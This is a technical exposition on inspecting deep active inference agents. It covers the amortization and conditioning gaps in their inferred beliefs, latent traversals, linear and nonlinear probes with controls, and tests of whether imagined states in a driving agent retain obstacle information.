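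Refinement by gradient steps can get stuck in a local optimum. If the posterior has two well-separated peaks with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the encoder has settled on the smaller one, refinement stays there and yields almost no improvement, even though moving to the larger peak would lower the free energy by 2.2 nats. Restarting from the prior and from several random points, and keeping the best result, makes missing the larger peak less likely. Cremer and colleagues started from the prior.

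Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, fitted a model of how a drug passes through the body to data from 12 patients. In one run they dropped the encoder and optimised each patient's belief directly. The resulting beliefs were still about 2.5 nats short of the best Gaussians, because fixed-size steps on noisy gradients keep moving around the optimum. An inspector who used such a result as the reference would underestimate the encoder's error. Shrinking the steps towards the end and averaging over more samples both help.

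A belief can agree with the generative model and still be false if the model is wrong, as with the agents that misread bar charts. Suppose the sensor in the Gaussian example is faulty and reads 6 when the true state is 2. The encoder's mean of 2 is then correct by accident. Refinement moves the mean to 3, which lowers the free energy by 1 nat but makes the belief less accurate.

The check also can't reveal an approximation gap, because refinement stays within the same family of distributions. Detecting one requires a reference posterior without a fixed shape. *Neural Diffusion Intensity Models for Point Process Data* (2026) compares a network's posterior with samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough. The paper discards the first 10,000 iterations of each chain.

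Because the check takes a lot of computation, it makes sense to start with observations that the encoder didn't train on, especially unusual ones. High free energy helps find these but can't replace the check. In the example, the exact posterior's free energy averages 1.77, so the reading of 6 would stand out even with a perfect encoder. Other good candidates are observations where the encoder's output is far from the transition network's prediction, ambiguous scenes that could produce two peaks in the posterior, and moments when two actions had nearly equal scores, so a small error in the belief could change the choice.

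### How large the gaps are

Cremer and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on three image datasets and measured both gaps, in nats per image, for encoders that output Gaussians with independent dimensions.

| Dataset | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, reduced to 3 bits per pixel) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

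The amortization gap grew faster as the images became harder. The CIFAR model has 50 latent dimensions. If its posteriors were Gaussian and the encoder got only the means wrong, a gap of 37.47 nats would correspond to an error of about 1.2 standard deviations in every dimension.

These numbers are from 2018 and from small networks, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in a current agent. The causes Cremer and colleagues identified are more useful. Widening the encoder's hidden layers from 200 to 500 units reduced the amortization gap to 1.11 on MNIST and 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. When they kept a trained MNIST decoder and gave it a new encoder with no hidden layers, the gap was 43.22. They also found that the decoder adapts to the encoder during training, so that the exact posteriors become more Gaussian. A small approximation gap can therefore mean that training has pushed the model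 towards beliefs whose shape the encoder can express.

The table covers only training images. On held-out images, Cremer and colleagues found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Inference Regularization*, measured the two gaps combined on test images and found 8.54 nats on MNIST and 28.90 on a dataset of object silhouettes. Their models differ from those of Cremer and colleagues, so the MNIST figures aren't directly comparable. When Shu and colleagues made the encoder smoother by adding noise to its input during training, the combined gaps fell to 6.34 and 23.40. The same change didn't help on a third dataset, of characters from many alphabets. A more flexible encoder can thus be more accurate on familiar observations but less accurate on new ones, so there is good reason to run the check on new ones first.

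More recent measurements use problems small enough to calculate the right answer. In *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference*, Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues (2026) specified a generative model with two latent dimensions by hand and trained only the encoder. A standard encoder reached a free energy of 7.83, while a version in which a second network adjusts the encoder's weights for each input reached 6.36. Both output Gaussians, so the standard encoder's amortization gap was at least 1.47 nats. Its means were 1.44 posterior standard deviations from the most probable state, almost the same as the 1.41 in the sensor example. However, the standard encoder had only two hidden units, and enlarging it from 20 parameters to about 116 closed most of the difference.

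Rohleff and Schropp could also calculate the best Gaussians almost exactly, because their model has only three latent quantities per patient: the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and the volume through which it spreads. Over all 12 patients, the approximation gap was 0.06 nats and the encoder added another 3.16 nats of error. Some of that added error comes from noisy training steps, not from sharing weights between patients. An encoder can therefore miss the right belief even when we know what every latent variable represents.

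The amortization gap also depends on how the encoder summarises its input. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies networks that infer a function from $n$ examples. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if the encoder averages features of the examples, and in proportion to $1/n^2$ if it averages products of features, which preserves more information about how the features vary together. The gap therefore needs to be measured separately for each architecture.

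None of these models acts. In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) refined the latent state of DreamerV3, an agent that uses an RSSM. They kept its weights fixed and adjusted its memory vector by gradient steps before each action. Reconstructions and task scores improved in 3D navigation tasks, and agents with less training gained most. This suggests that errors in the inferred state reduce an agent's performance. But the steps reduced uncertainty about imagined futures instead of the free energy of the current observation, so the improvement isn't a clean measurement of the amortization gap. The gradients also passed through the network that chooses actions, so some of the improvement may have come from steering the agent towards more predictable futures.

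### When the encoder sees too little of the sequence

Sequence models have a further error when the encoder doesn't receive everything that the exact posterior depends on. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) call this the conditioning gap in *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*. It remains even if the variational family is unlimited and the encoder is as good as it can be.

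Later observations carry information about the present state. If a ball rolls behind a screen, the next frame may show where it was. Training uses recorded sequences, so the loss compares the encoder's belief with posteriors conditioned on the whole recording. An encoder that receives only past observations must output the same belief whichever future follows.

Let $C$ be what the encoder sees and $\bar{C}$ what it doesn't. The correct belief given $C$ is the average of the full posteriors over the possible values of $\bar{C}$. The belief that minimises the loss averages their logarithms instead:

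$$p(s \mid C) = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{C} \mid C}\big[p(s \mid C, \bar{C})\big], \qquad q(s \mid C) \propto \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\bar{C} \mid C}\big[\ln p(s \mid C, \bar{C})\big]\Big)$$

Averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the posteriors, so a state that is nearly impossible in one future gets a low probability overall. Suppose the ball is equally likely to come out on the left or the right of the screen.

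| Where the ball is now | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior if it comes out on the left | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Posterior if it comes out on the right | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.899 |
| Correct belief from the past alone | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.450 |
| Belief that minimises the loss | 0.187 | 0.625 | 0.187 |

The best possible encoder reports that the ball is probably in the middle, where it is only one time in ten.

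The error can also make an agent overconfident. If the encoder in the sensor example never received the reading, its correct belief would be the prior, with a variance of 1. The loss instead favours a variance of 0.5, as if the encoder had seen the reading. (Bayer and colleagues print an even smaller variance for a similar example, but the algebra gives the same variance as the full posterior.)

Bayer and colleagues list the original RSSM agent of Hafner and colleagues among the models whose encoders don't receive future observations. The encoder of Fountas and colleagues receives even less information, since it takes only the current image. The gap disappears if the missing information wouldn't change the belief, for example because the world is deterministic or each observation reveals the full state. Bayer and colleagues suspect that standard test environments contain too many such cases,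 which would explain why several earlier studies found little benefit from giving the encoder more information.

Bayer and colleagues chose less convenient data for their own experiments. In one, the model receives handwritten digits one row at a time, so the same first rows could belong to a 3, an 8, a 9 or a 0. The free energy was 98.99 nats with an encoder that saw only the rows so far, and 88.45 with one that saw the whole digit. In another, the models predicted a drone's path from its past positions. Even when they inferred the drone's current state with a particle filter, a sampling method that bypasses the encoder, the model trained with full information predicted better. The restricted encoder had damaged the generative model itself during training, and a refinement check that holds this model fixed can't detect such damage.

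An inspector of a sequential agent also has to decide which belief to compare with the encoder's output. Refining with the current observation and the previous latent state gives the belief the agent could have had when it acted. Adding the rest of the recording gives the belief it should have with hindsight, but the encoder's output may differ from that belief only because the agent didn't yet have the extra information.

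### A correct belief without a name

If refining the belief from several starting points barely changes the free energy, the mean or the action, the encoder's output is close to the best belief in its family for that observation. The inspector can then treat that output as the belief the generative model implies, apart from any approximation gap, and look elsewhere for the cause of a strange action.

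The result doesn't depend on what the latent state represents. In the sensor example, a designer could replace $s$ with $-s$ in the prior, the sensor model and the encoder. At a reading of 6, the exact posterior would then have a mean of −3 and the encoder would return −2, but the gap would still be 1 nat. In an agent with ten latent dimensions, the designer could also reorder the dimensions, and no free energy or action would change as long as every network used the new order. An inspector therefore can't tell what a dimension represents from its sign or its position in the vector.

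## Finding out what the latent states stand for

Training permits changes that reverse a latent dimension's sign, move it to another place in the vector, or blend it with other dimensions. The first two keep the dimension intact, but after blending, no single number in the latent state matches anything a person would name. An inspector therefore has to find out by experiment what information the vector contains.

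### Why training gives the coordinates no names

Suppose an agent watches a shape moving around in an image. The shape's horizontal position $x$ and vertical position $y$ are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution. One trained agent might have the latent state $(x, y)$. Another might have the same state rotated by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{y-x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

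The second agent's decoder can undo the rotation before it draws the image, so every image keeps the same likelihood. The prior doesn't change either, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin, which rotation preserves. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove that free energy also stays the same, as long as the encoder's Gaussian can rotate too.

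Both agents see equally well, but their latent coordinates mean different things. If the shape moves one unit to the right, the first agent's first coordinate rises by 1 and its second does not change. In the second agent, $u_1$ rises by 0.71 and $u_2$ falls by 0.71. The table shows how much of the variance in horizontal position a linear probe can explain. A linear probe is a weighted sum of latent coordinates, fitted to labelled examples.

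| Coordinates the probe reads | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 100% | 50% |
| Second only | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

In the second agent, each coordinate's correlation with $x$ has magnitude $1/\sqrt{2}$, so each explains half of the variance in $x$. Together they determine $x$ exactly, since $x = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. With ten independent factors and an arbitrary rotation of ten dimensions, a single coordinate would explain on average a tenth of the variance in any one factor.

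Adding actions and a transition network doesn't rule out a rotation of the latent states, because the network can undo the rotation, make its prediction and rotate the result back. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a model with Gaussian states, linear dynamics and sufficiently varied actions recovers the true states and dynamics, but only up to a shared rotation. That model has no decoder and doesn't output a separate Gaussian for each observation, so the proof doesn't directly cover agents with these features.

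Most encoders in deep active inference agents output a diagonal Gaussian, which has no correlations between dimensions. This partly breaks the symmetry. Suppose the posterior given an image has a standard deviation of 0.1 for horizontal position and 0.5 for vertical position. In the first agent, the errors in the two coordinates are independent, so a diagonal Gaussian fits the posterior exactly. In the second agent, the errors have a correlation of 0.92, which a diagonal Gaussian can't represent. The best diagonal fit has a free energy 0.96 nats higher, so training favours the first agent.

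But if both standard deviations are 0.1, the errors are independent at every angle, so training doesn't push the axes toward any particular one. An agent that sees horizontal and vertical position equally well could easily end up with diagonal axes.

Rolínek and colleagues find that a diagonal encoder pushes the decoder towards a state where small changes to different coordinates alter the image in perpendicular directions. These directions are much like the axes found by principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions of greatest variation in a dataset. The researchers call the effect accidental because designers probably chose diagonal Gaussians to simplify the computation. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) finds the same preference in factor analysis, a simple linear model. But the preferred axes depend on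 how pixels vary, and they aren't guaranteed to match named quantities.

### What the impossibility result proves

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee learning a disentangled representation, in which each coordinate encodes a separate factor, from unlabelled observations alone.

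The theorem shows that, for any set of two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many invertible functions mix all of them together without changing their joint distribution. A suitable decoder can then produce the same images from the mixed variables, so no number of images alone is enough to tell which version generated them. A representation that is disentangled for one version is entangled for the other. The result extends beyond Gaussians and rotations to distributions such as the uniform, which rotation would change.

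The proof assumes that the learner receives only separate observations and that the designer places no restrictions on the model or the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that favours the disentangled version. An active inference agent also has information from the order of its observations and from its own actions, neither of which the theorem covers.

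Such extra structure can help when the factors fit its assumptions. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) removes the rotation when each factor affects a different set of pixels, because a mixed coordinate then affects more pixels than a pure one. The moving shape does not meet this condition, since its horizontal and vertical positions both affect every pixel it can reach. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) instead separates factors by which actions influence them. That could work for the shape, because "left" and "right" change only $x$, but it requires an architecture built for the purpose.

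Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven datasets, using six training methods, ten latent dimensions and 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of training method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Quantities that need no labels, such as free energy and reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the well-disentangled runs.

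An inspector should redo the analysis of what the latent states stand for whenever someone retrains the agent, even with the same code. Low free energy is not evidence that the agent's latent coordinates have separate meanings.

### Varying one coordinate

The simplest way to study a latent dimension is a latent traversal, which requires no labels. The inspector encodes an image, changes one coordinate in small steps while holding the others fixed, and looks at the image the decoder produces at each step. If the shape slides to the right and nothing else changes, the coordinate appears to control horizontal position. For the second agent above, changing $u_1$ would move the shape diagonally, so the inspector would see that $u_1$ mixes horizontal and vertical position.

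Fountas and colleagues ran latent traversals on their dSprites agent, whose images show squares, ellipses and hearts. Of the ten dimensions, $s_8$ changes the type of shape and $s_9$ changes the top pixels, where the task displays the reward. For each dimension, they also plotted its distribution over 1,000 random observations and its rank correlation with the reward and the dataset's four continuous factors. Shape type has no natural order for a rank correlation to use, so the traversal is the only evidence that $s_8$ represents it.

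They also claim that their agents learn disentangled representations automatically, which they measure by total correlation, a quantity that is zero when the dimensions are statistically independent. Agents with the adjustable precision factor did better than both an agent with a fixed factor and an ordinary variational autoencoder. But total correlation can be zero without disentanglement, as it is for $u_1$ and $u_2$, which are independent even though each mixes two positions equally. In tests by Locatello and colleagues, estimated total correlation was among the scores that failed to identify disentangled models. The traversals are better evidence, though they cover an agent whose designers already knew what to look for.

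The explanation for the effect is also open to question. Fountas and colleagues argue that a higher precision factor pushes the encoder towards independent dimensions because the transition network predicts each dimension with its own variance. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper wrote that it was unclear why this scaling would disentangle anything. *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021), which reports experiments with the same agent, comments that the agent's networks make the approach scalable but less interpretable.

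A traversal can miss information even when the images look clear. If a dimension contains information that the decoder ignores, changing it won't alter the images, but a policy network could still use it to choose actions. Variational autoencoders often have dimensions that the decoder ignores, though Rolínek and colleagues describe these as mostly noise, with a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 for every image. If a dimension has no visible effect, an inspector should check whether its mean varies between observations before dismissing it.

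The effect of changing a coordinate can also depend on the starting image. The same coordinate might move a square but rotate a heart, so one row of pictures isn't enough to show what it stands for. Changing one coordinate while fixing the rest can also produce a combination that never occurred in training, and the image decoded from it is weak evidence of how the agent normally represents the world.

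### Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe runs in the other direction, from the latent state to a named quantity. The inspector freezes the agent, collects latent states along with true values such as the position of an object, fits the probe on some of these examples and tests it on the rest. The usual score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the probe}}{\text{variance of the quantity}}$$

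A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe that fits accidental patterns in its training examples can do worse than that on new ones, giving a negative score. Test examples should come from different episodes than the training examples, because neighbouring frames are so similar that a probe could partly memorise the answers.

A linear probe handles rotated latent coordinates well, since it can combine them with any weights. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) makes this point for models that recover the true state up to a linear transformation. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) notes that a latent space with spare dimensions may spread one factor over several of them, which is another reason to read several coordinates at once.

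A linear probe can miss information that the latent state contains, because it computes only a weighted sum of the latent coordinates. Suppose two coordinates contain the sine and cosine of a shape's angle, and the angle is equally likely to take any value from −180 to 180 degrees. These coordinates determine the angle completely, yet the best linear probe for it has an $R^2$ of only 0.61. A linear probe for the sine or cosine would score 1, so a low score may reflect how the label was encoded rather than missing information.

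A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), can recover the angle in either form. The choice of probe can change which of two models looks better. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) compares two world models (learned models of how an environment changes) on a block-pushing task. A linear probe recovers the block's angle more accurately from the older model, while an MLP recovers it more accurately from the newer one.

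Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used MLP probes to test three kinds of world model, including DreamerV3, on simulated tasks such as CartPole. They collected 1,000 episodes with random actions to cover a wide range of situations, and kept whole episodes out of the probes' training data. As a baseline, they used the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers. The error for positions was mostly between 0 and 7% of this baseline. For velocities it was between 3 and 22%, and models that learned from images did consistently worse than models that received the true state. Velocity is therefore a natural first variable to probe in an agent that learns from a camera.

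A nonlinear probe's flexibility is also a weakness, because the more the probe can compute itself, the weaker its success is as evidence about the agent. For example, a large enough network could find a ball in a raw image, but nobody would conclude that the image "represents" the ball's coordinates.

### Control probes

A control probe shows how high a probe could score even if the agent had not learned the quantity. Three baselines are common, and each rules out a different explanation for a high score.

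As one control, the inspector shuffles the labels, so that each latent state is paired with the label of another state chosen at random. A good score would then suggest a mistake in the procedure, such as overlap between training and test examples. A second control is to probe an untrained copy of the encoder, since its output may preserve much of the image without any learning. A third is to train a probe on the raw pixels. If it does as well as a probe on the latent state, the quantity was already easy to read from the image, and the agent only had to preserve it.

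In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a stricter control for probes of language models. They gave every word a fixed random label, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as MLP probes but were more selective.

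Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% accuracy on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task, although other tests suggested that it relied heavily on the model's representations. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that representations can't contain random labels. But a representation that identifies a word also makes that word's random label easy to learn. Likewise, if a latent state encodes an object's exact position, a probe could easily learn a fixed random label for each position.

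Ordinary shuffling also misses correlations between named quantities. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle, so a good player's paddle follows the ball. If their horizontal positions have a correlation of 0.9, a probe that reads only the paddle's position can predict the ball's position with an $R^2$ of 0.81.

An inspector can check whether a probe is only inferring the ball's position from the paddle's by shuffling the ball's positions among frames where the paddle is in the same place. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use the paddle's position, so it also scores about 0.81. Only a higher score on the real labels indicates separate information about the ball. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for language models, where a state's position in the text could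 give away the answer. All 50 of the main probes beat controls with labels shuffled within each position.

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that someone could read the quantity from the latent state. The agent's own networks may never use it.

### Shifting the state along a probe's direction

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in latent space. To test whether the agent uses the information, an inspector can push the latent state along this direction and see how the later networks respond:

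$$s' = s + \alpha \hat{w}$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. For horizontal position in the rotated agent, $\hat{w}$ is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. A push of size 1 raises $x$ by 1 and leaves $y$ unchanged, so the decoded shape should move straight right. In a deep active inference agent, the inspector can feed the same altered state to the decoder, the transition network and the networks that choose actions to find out which of them depend on the probed information.

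Two checks are needed before concluding that the agent uses the quantity. The prediction should change as expected, with the shape moving to the right rather than just looking different. The push should also have more effect than random pushes of the same length, because a large enough disturbance in almost any direction will change a network's output.

A probe's direction can also be the wrong one to push the latent state along. Suppose the latent state is $(x+y,\; y)$. The probe reads $x$ by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its weights point along $(1,-1)$. Pushing in that direction lowers the second coordinate, which also moves the shape vertically. Changing $x$ alone requires pushing along $(1,0)$. A probe's weights describe how to read a quantity from the latent state, which can differ from how the latent state changes when that quantity changes.

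A small effect can also be misleading. If the latent state stores the same information twice, altering one copy might change little because the networks rely on the other.

### Probing IRIS and DIAMOND

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Xinyu Zhang, 2026) applies most of these methods to two reinforcement learning world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS converts each 64 by 64 image into 16 tokens from a learned codebook of 512 and uses a ten-layer transformer to predict the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next image by starting with noise and gradually removing it. Its network compresses the image to a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then expands it again, while shortcuts carry detail around the bottleneck.

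Both models learn to represent images and predict what follows an action, without labels for objects such as balls. They are not active inference agents, since they have no EFE and no compact Gaussian belief like the one Fountas and colleagues use. But probing works the same way whether an agent later uses the representation to maximise reward or to minimise EFE. The study is therefore evidence that this kind of training can produce readable states, although its scores can't stand in for measurements on an active inference agent.

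Zhang collected 10,000 frames per game and read the true positions and scores from the Atari's memory. For each layer and quantity, Zhang trained a linear probe and an MLP and measured $R^2$ on held-out frames with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives the best layer's result for Breakout, with three controls.

| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
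| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, MLP | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

Probes recover the paddle and the score almost perfectly, but they do just as well on raw pixels, so these results are little evidence of learning. The ball's position is more informative, because probes can read it from both models but not from raw pixels. Even so, an $R^2$ of 0.85 means a typical error of 39% of the standard deviation of the ball's position, and 0.58 means 65%. In Pong, linear probes read the ball's position much better, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND, and MLP probes reached 0.995 and 0.99. Zhang suggests that Pong is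 easier because it has fewer objects and no bricks.

The controls are weaker than the large gaps suggest. A probe with all its weights set to zero would score about 0, so the score of −1.31 partly reflects overfitting, and stronger regularisation would probably have raised it. The random network failed even on the paddle, which is plainly visible in the pixels, so it was a poor baseline for what an image contains. None of the controls tests whether the probe for the ball partly relies on the paddle's position. That might be one reason the ball's horizontal position is easier to read than its vertical one in Breakout, where the paddle moves only sideways.

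Comparing layers also shows where a variable can be decoded, and with which kind of probe. In IRIS, the part that turns images into tokens already had an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the ten transformer layers added only 0.02. In DIAMOND, the linear score was as low as −1.45 in the early layers and peaked at 0.81 in the bottleneck. In one later layer it was −0.27, but an MLP reached 0.91 there, so a linear probe alone would have missed the information. Zhang describes the representations as approximately linear, which fits IRIS and DIAMOND's bottleneck better than DIAMOND's later layers.

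In Breakout, Zhang then shifted the states in the transformer's layer 5 along the probe directions and measured how much IRIS's next-token predictions changed. Larger shifts led to larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97 for both ball coordinates and the paddle. At a shift of 40, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations and relies more on the paddle than the ball.

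That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Zhang measured the size of the change but not whether the predicted ball or paddle moved the right way, and reports no comparison with random directions. A bigger push in any direction will usually change the output more, so even a meaningless direction should produce a high correlation. The difference between paddle and ball is more suggestive, but without a baseline it is hard to tell whether 0.002 reflects a real effect.

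In a separate test, Zhang replaced the 16 image tokens one at a time with zeros, an average or a random codebook entry. The tokens' order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements. Replacing the token that covers part of the score and bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted tokens. This supports the claim that the model uses that region of the image, though it doesn't show which quantity in the region matters.

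Zhang lists three limitations. Both games are two-dimensional, so the results may not extend to 3D environments. The probes read single frames and may miss information that the transformer spreads over time. Shifting along one direction is a coarse intervention, and more targeted methods could give better evidence. The first two limitations apply directly to agents with a camera and a memory, such as Fujii and Murata's robot arm. Anyone inspecting such an agent would also have to probe its imagined states separately, since a readable filtered state doesn't guarantee a readable prediction.

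### Quantities that nobody labelled

Zhang could test for the ball's position because the Atari's memory contains its coordinates, and Fountas and colleagues could check their traversals against the known factors of dSprites. A robot arm in a real workspace has no such record, so someone would have to mark each ball's position in the camera images, including the balls hidden under a lid. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) notes that continuous latent states have no built-in vocabulary, so labels for them have to come from outside the model.

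An inspector can at least check how much of each latent coordinate the named quantities explain by reversing the regression and predicting the coordinate from all of them. In the rotated example, horizontal position explains only half the variance of $u_1$. The other half could come from an unnamed quantity, from noise or from a nonlinear encoding of something already on the list, and the regression can't distinguish between them. Sparse autoencoders can search a network's activations for features without labels, but a person still has to work out what each feature represents.

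Probing's most serious limit is that it finds only quantities that someone thought of and could label. Suppose a deep version of the door robot has learned to track the lamp in the corridor. If the lamp is usually on when the door is open, a probe for "door open" will score well and pass the standard controls. To discover the mistake, the inspector would have to suspect that the lamp mattered and then get a label for it.

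## Testing what the transition network carries forward

A probe on filtered states shows what information the agent had when an observation arrived, but the agent plans by starting from the latest filtered state, applying the transition network repeatedly, and scoring the imagined states that result. If the filtered state represents an obstacle and the imagined states don't, the agent plans as though the road were clear, even though every probe on its filtered states could still succeed.

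If the door robot lost information when making a prediction, an inspector would notice, because its predictions have the same labels as its beliefs. It multiplied its belief by table B to predict "open" with probability 0.96 after a push. In a deep agent, the transition network takes one unnamed vector and outputs another, so an inspector has to test whether the second still contains the information in the first.

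Training only weakly penalizes the transition network for losing small but important details. Suppose one latent coordinate is 1 when there is an obstacle ahead and 0 when the road is clear, and the transition network multiplies it by 0.95 at every step. If the encoder and the transition network both output a standard deviation of 0.2, the one-step error adds only 0.03 nats to the KL term. During training, the encoder restores the coordinate to 1 when the next image arrives, but there are no new images during planning, so the coordinate shrinks to 0.46 after 15 steps.

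In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot and trained two versions. One learned to predict a single step from recorded states, and the other learned from its own predictions over eight steps. On episodes that neither had seen, the one-step version had 5.9 times the error of the other after 368 steps. It was slightly more accurate at a single step, so a test of one-step predictions would have favoured the version that was much less accurate over long sequences.

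### Obstacles in a simulated driver's plans

Kwon and colleagues tested for this kind of loss in their active inference agent, which uses an RSSM and drives in the CARLA simulator. The agent learned its world model from 96,000 frames of expert driving. Its inputs are a small camera image, its speed and steering angle, and its heading and position relative to the lane. To choose an action, it scores imagined trajectories of 12 to 15 steps by their EFE.

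The agent avoided all 28 obstacles in 11 test episodes with help from the simulator. Its score included a penalty for staying in the lane when an obstacle was ahead, which the program calculated from the obstacle's true coordinates. Kwon and colleagues call these coordinates privileged because they come from the simulator instead of the agent's own perception. The penalty had a weight of 40, compared with 1 for the learned preference and 0.1 for information gain. Without this help, the agent avoided none of the nine obstacles it met on one of the routes.

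The agent could avoid obstacles unaided only if its preference ranked clear roads above blocked ones. The first learned preference, the mixture of Gaussians fitted to expert driving, instead gave states with an obstacle a log-probability 24.6 nats higher than clear states. Larger images reduced this gap to 2.3 nats, while adding depth information widened it to 68.1.

Kwon and colleagues then used a contrastive preference, which subtracts a multiple of a state's log-probability under a second model, fitted to states to be avoided:

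$$\ln p_{\text{pref}}(z) = \ln p_{\text{clean}}(z) - \alpha \ln p_{\text{avoid}}(z)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.2, clear states scored 1.1 nats higher than blocked ones. Kwon and colleagues also trained a version of the world model with an extra network that predicted from the latent state whether an obstacle was present. Clear states then scored 133.1 nats higher than blocked ones. The agent's preference now clearly separated blocked from clear roads on filtered states, but the agent still avoided no obstacles.

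The extra network also served as the probe. Kwon and colleagues collected 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, and recorded the probe's output on the filtered state at the moment of the encounter. They also ran the transition network forward 15 steps from that state, using the agent's planned actions, and applied the unchanged probe to the imagined states.

| State | AUC | Logit separation |
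|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| Imagined, 1 step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| Imagined, 5 steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| Imagined, 10 steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| Imagined, 15 steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen obstacle sequence higher than a randomly chosen clear one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Of the 10,000 possible pairs in the test, the probe ranked about 8,500 correctly on filtered states and about 7,100 after 15 imagined steps.

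A logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to an obstacle. Logit separation is the average logit for obstacle sequences minus the average for clear ones. A difference of 4.89 corresponds to odds about 133 times higher, and a difference of 2.11 to odds about 8 times higher. The separation fell by 57% in total, and nearly half of that fall occurred in the first step.

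If the transition network merely halved every logit, the separation would halve but the AUC would stay the same, because the ranking of the sequences wouldn't change. The fall in AUC is therefore better evidence that the probe can no longer distinguish some obstacle sequences from clear ones. With 100 sequences of each kind, each AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 to 0.07, but the overall fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

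### What might explain the fall besides lost information

Kwon and colleagues conclude that the transition network is the main bottleneck, but they are cautious about generalizing this result. They trained one world model with one random seed and tested it only on fixed routes with stationary obstacles.

Kwon and colleagues also trained the probe only on filtered states. Imagined states may represent an obstacle slightly differently, in a way this probe can't read. They argue that a fixed difference between the two kinds of state would cause a single drop at the first step, whereas the signal kept fading. That rules out a fixed difference, but not one that grows as the imagined states drift further from anything the encoder would output. A mismatch would also produce the large drop at the first step. They call a probe retrained on imagined states "the clean next test".

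Timing is another possible explanation. The study compares each imagined state with the filtered state at the start, rather than the one the agent would have reached at the same later moment. If the planned actions would have taken the car past an obstacle within 15 steps, a good model should stop representing an obstacle ahead. Kwon and colleagues had no true labels for the imagined moments, so they couldn't tell correct changes from forgetting.

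The failure to avoid obstacles is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Kwon and colleagues removed six privileged mechanisms at once, including the obstacle penalty, a reflexive steering override and ready-made movements. The agent may have failed partly because its planner rarely sampled a complete lane change, in which case it would have failed even with perfect imagined states. An experiment that kept the ready-made movements and removed only the coordinates would help distinguish these explanations.

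The probe also isn't an independent test of the latent states, because training it together with the world model pushed those states to represent obstacles. An agent trained without this extra signal might represent obstacles less clearly from the start.

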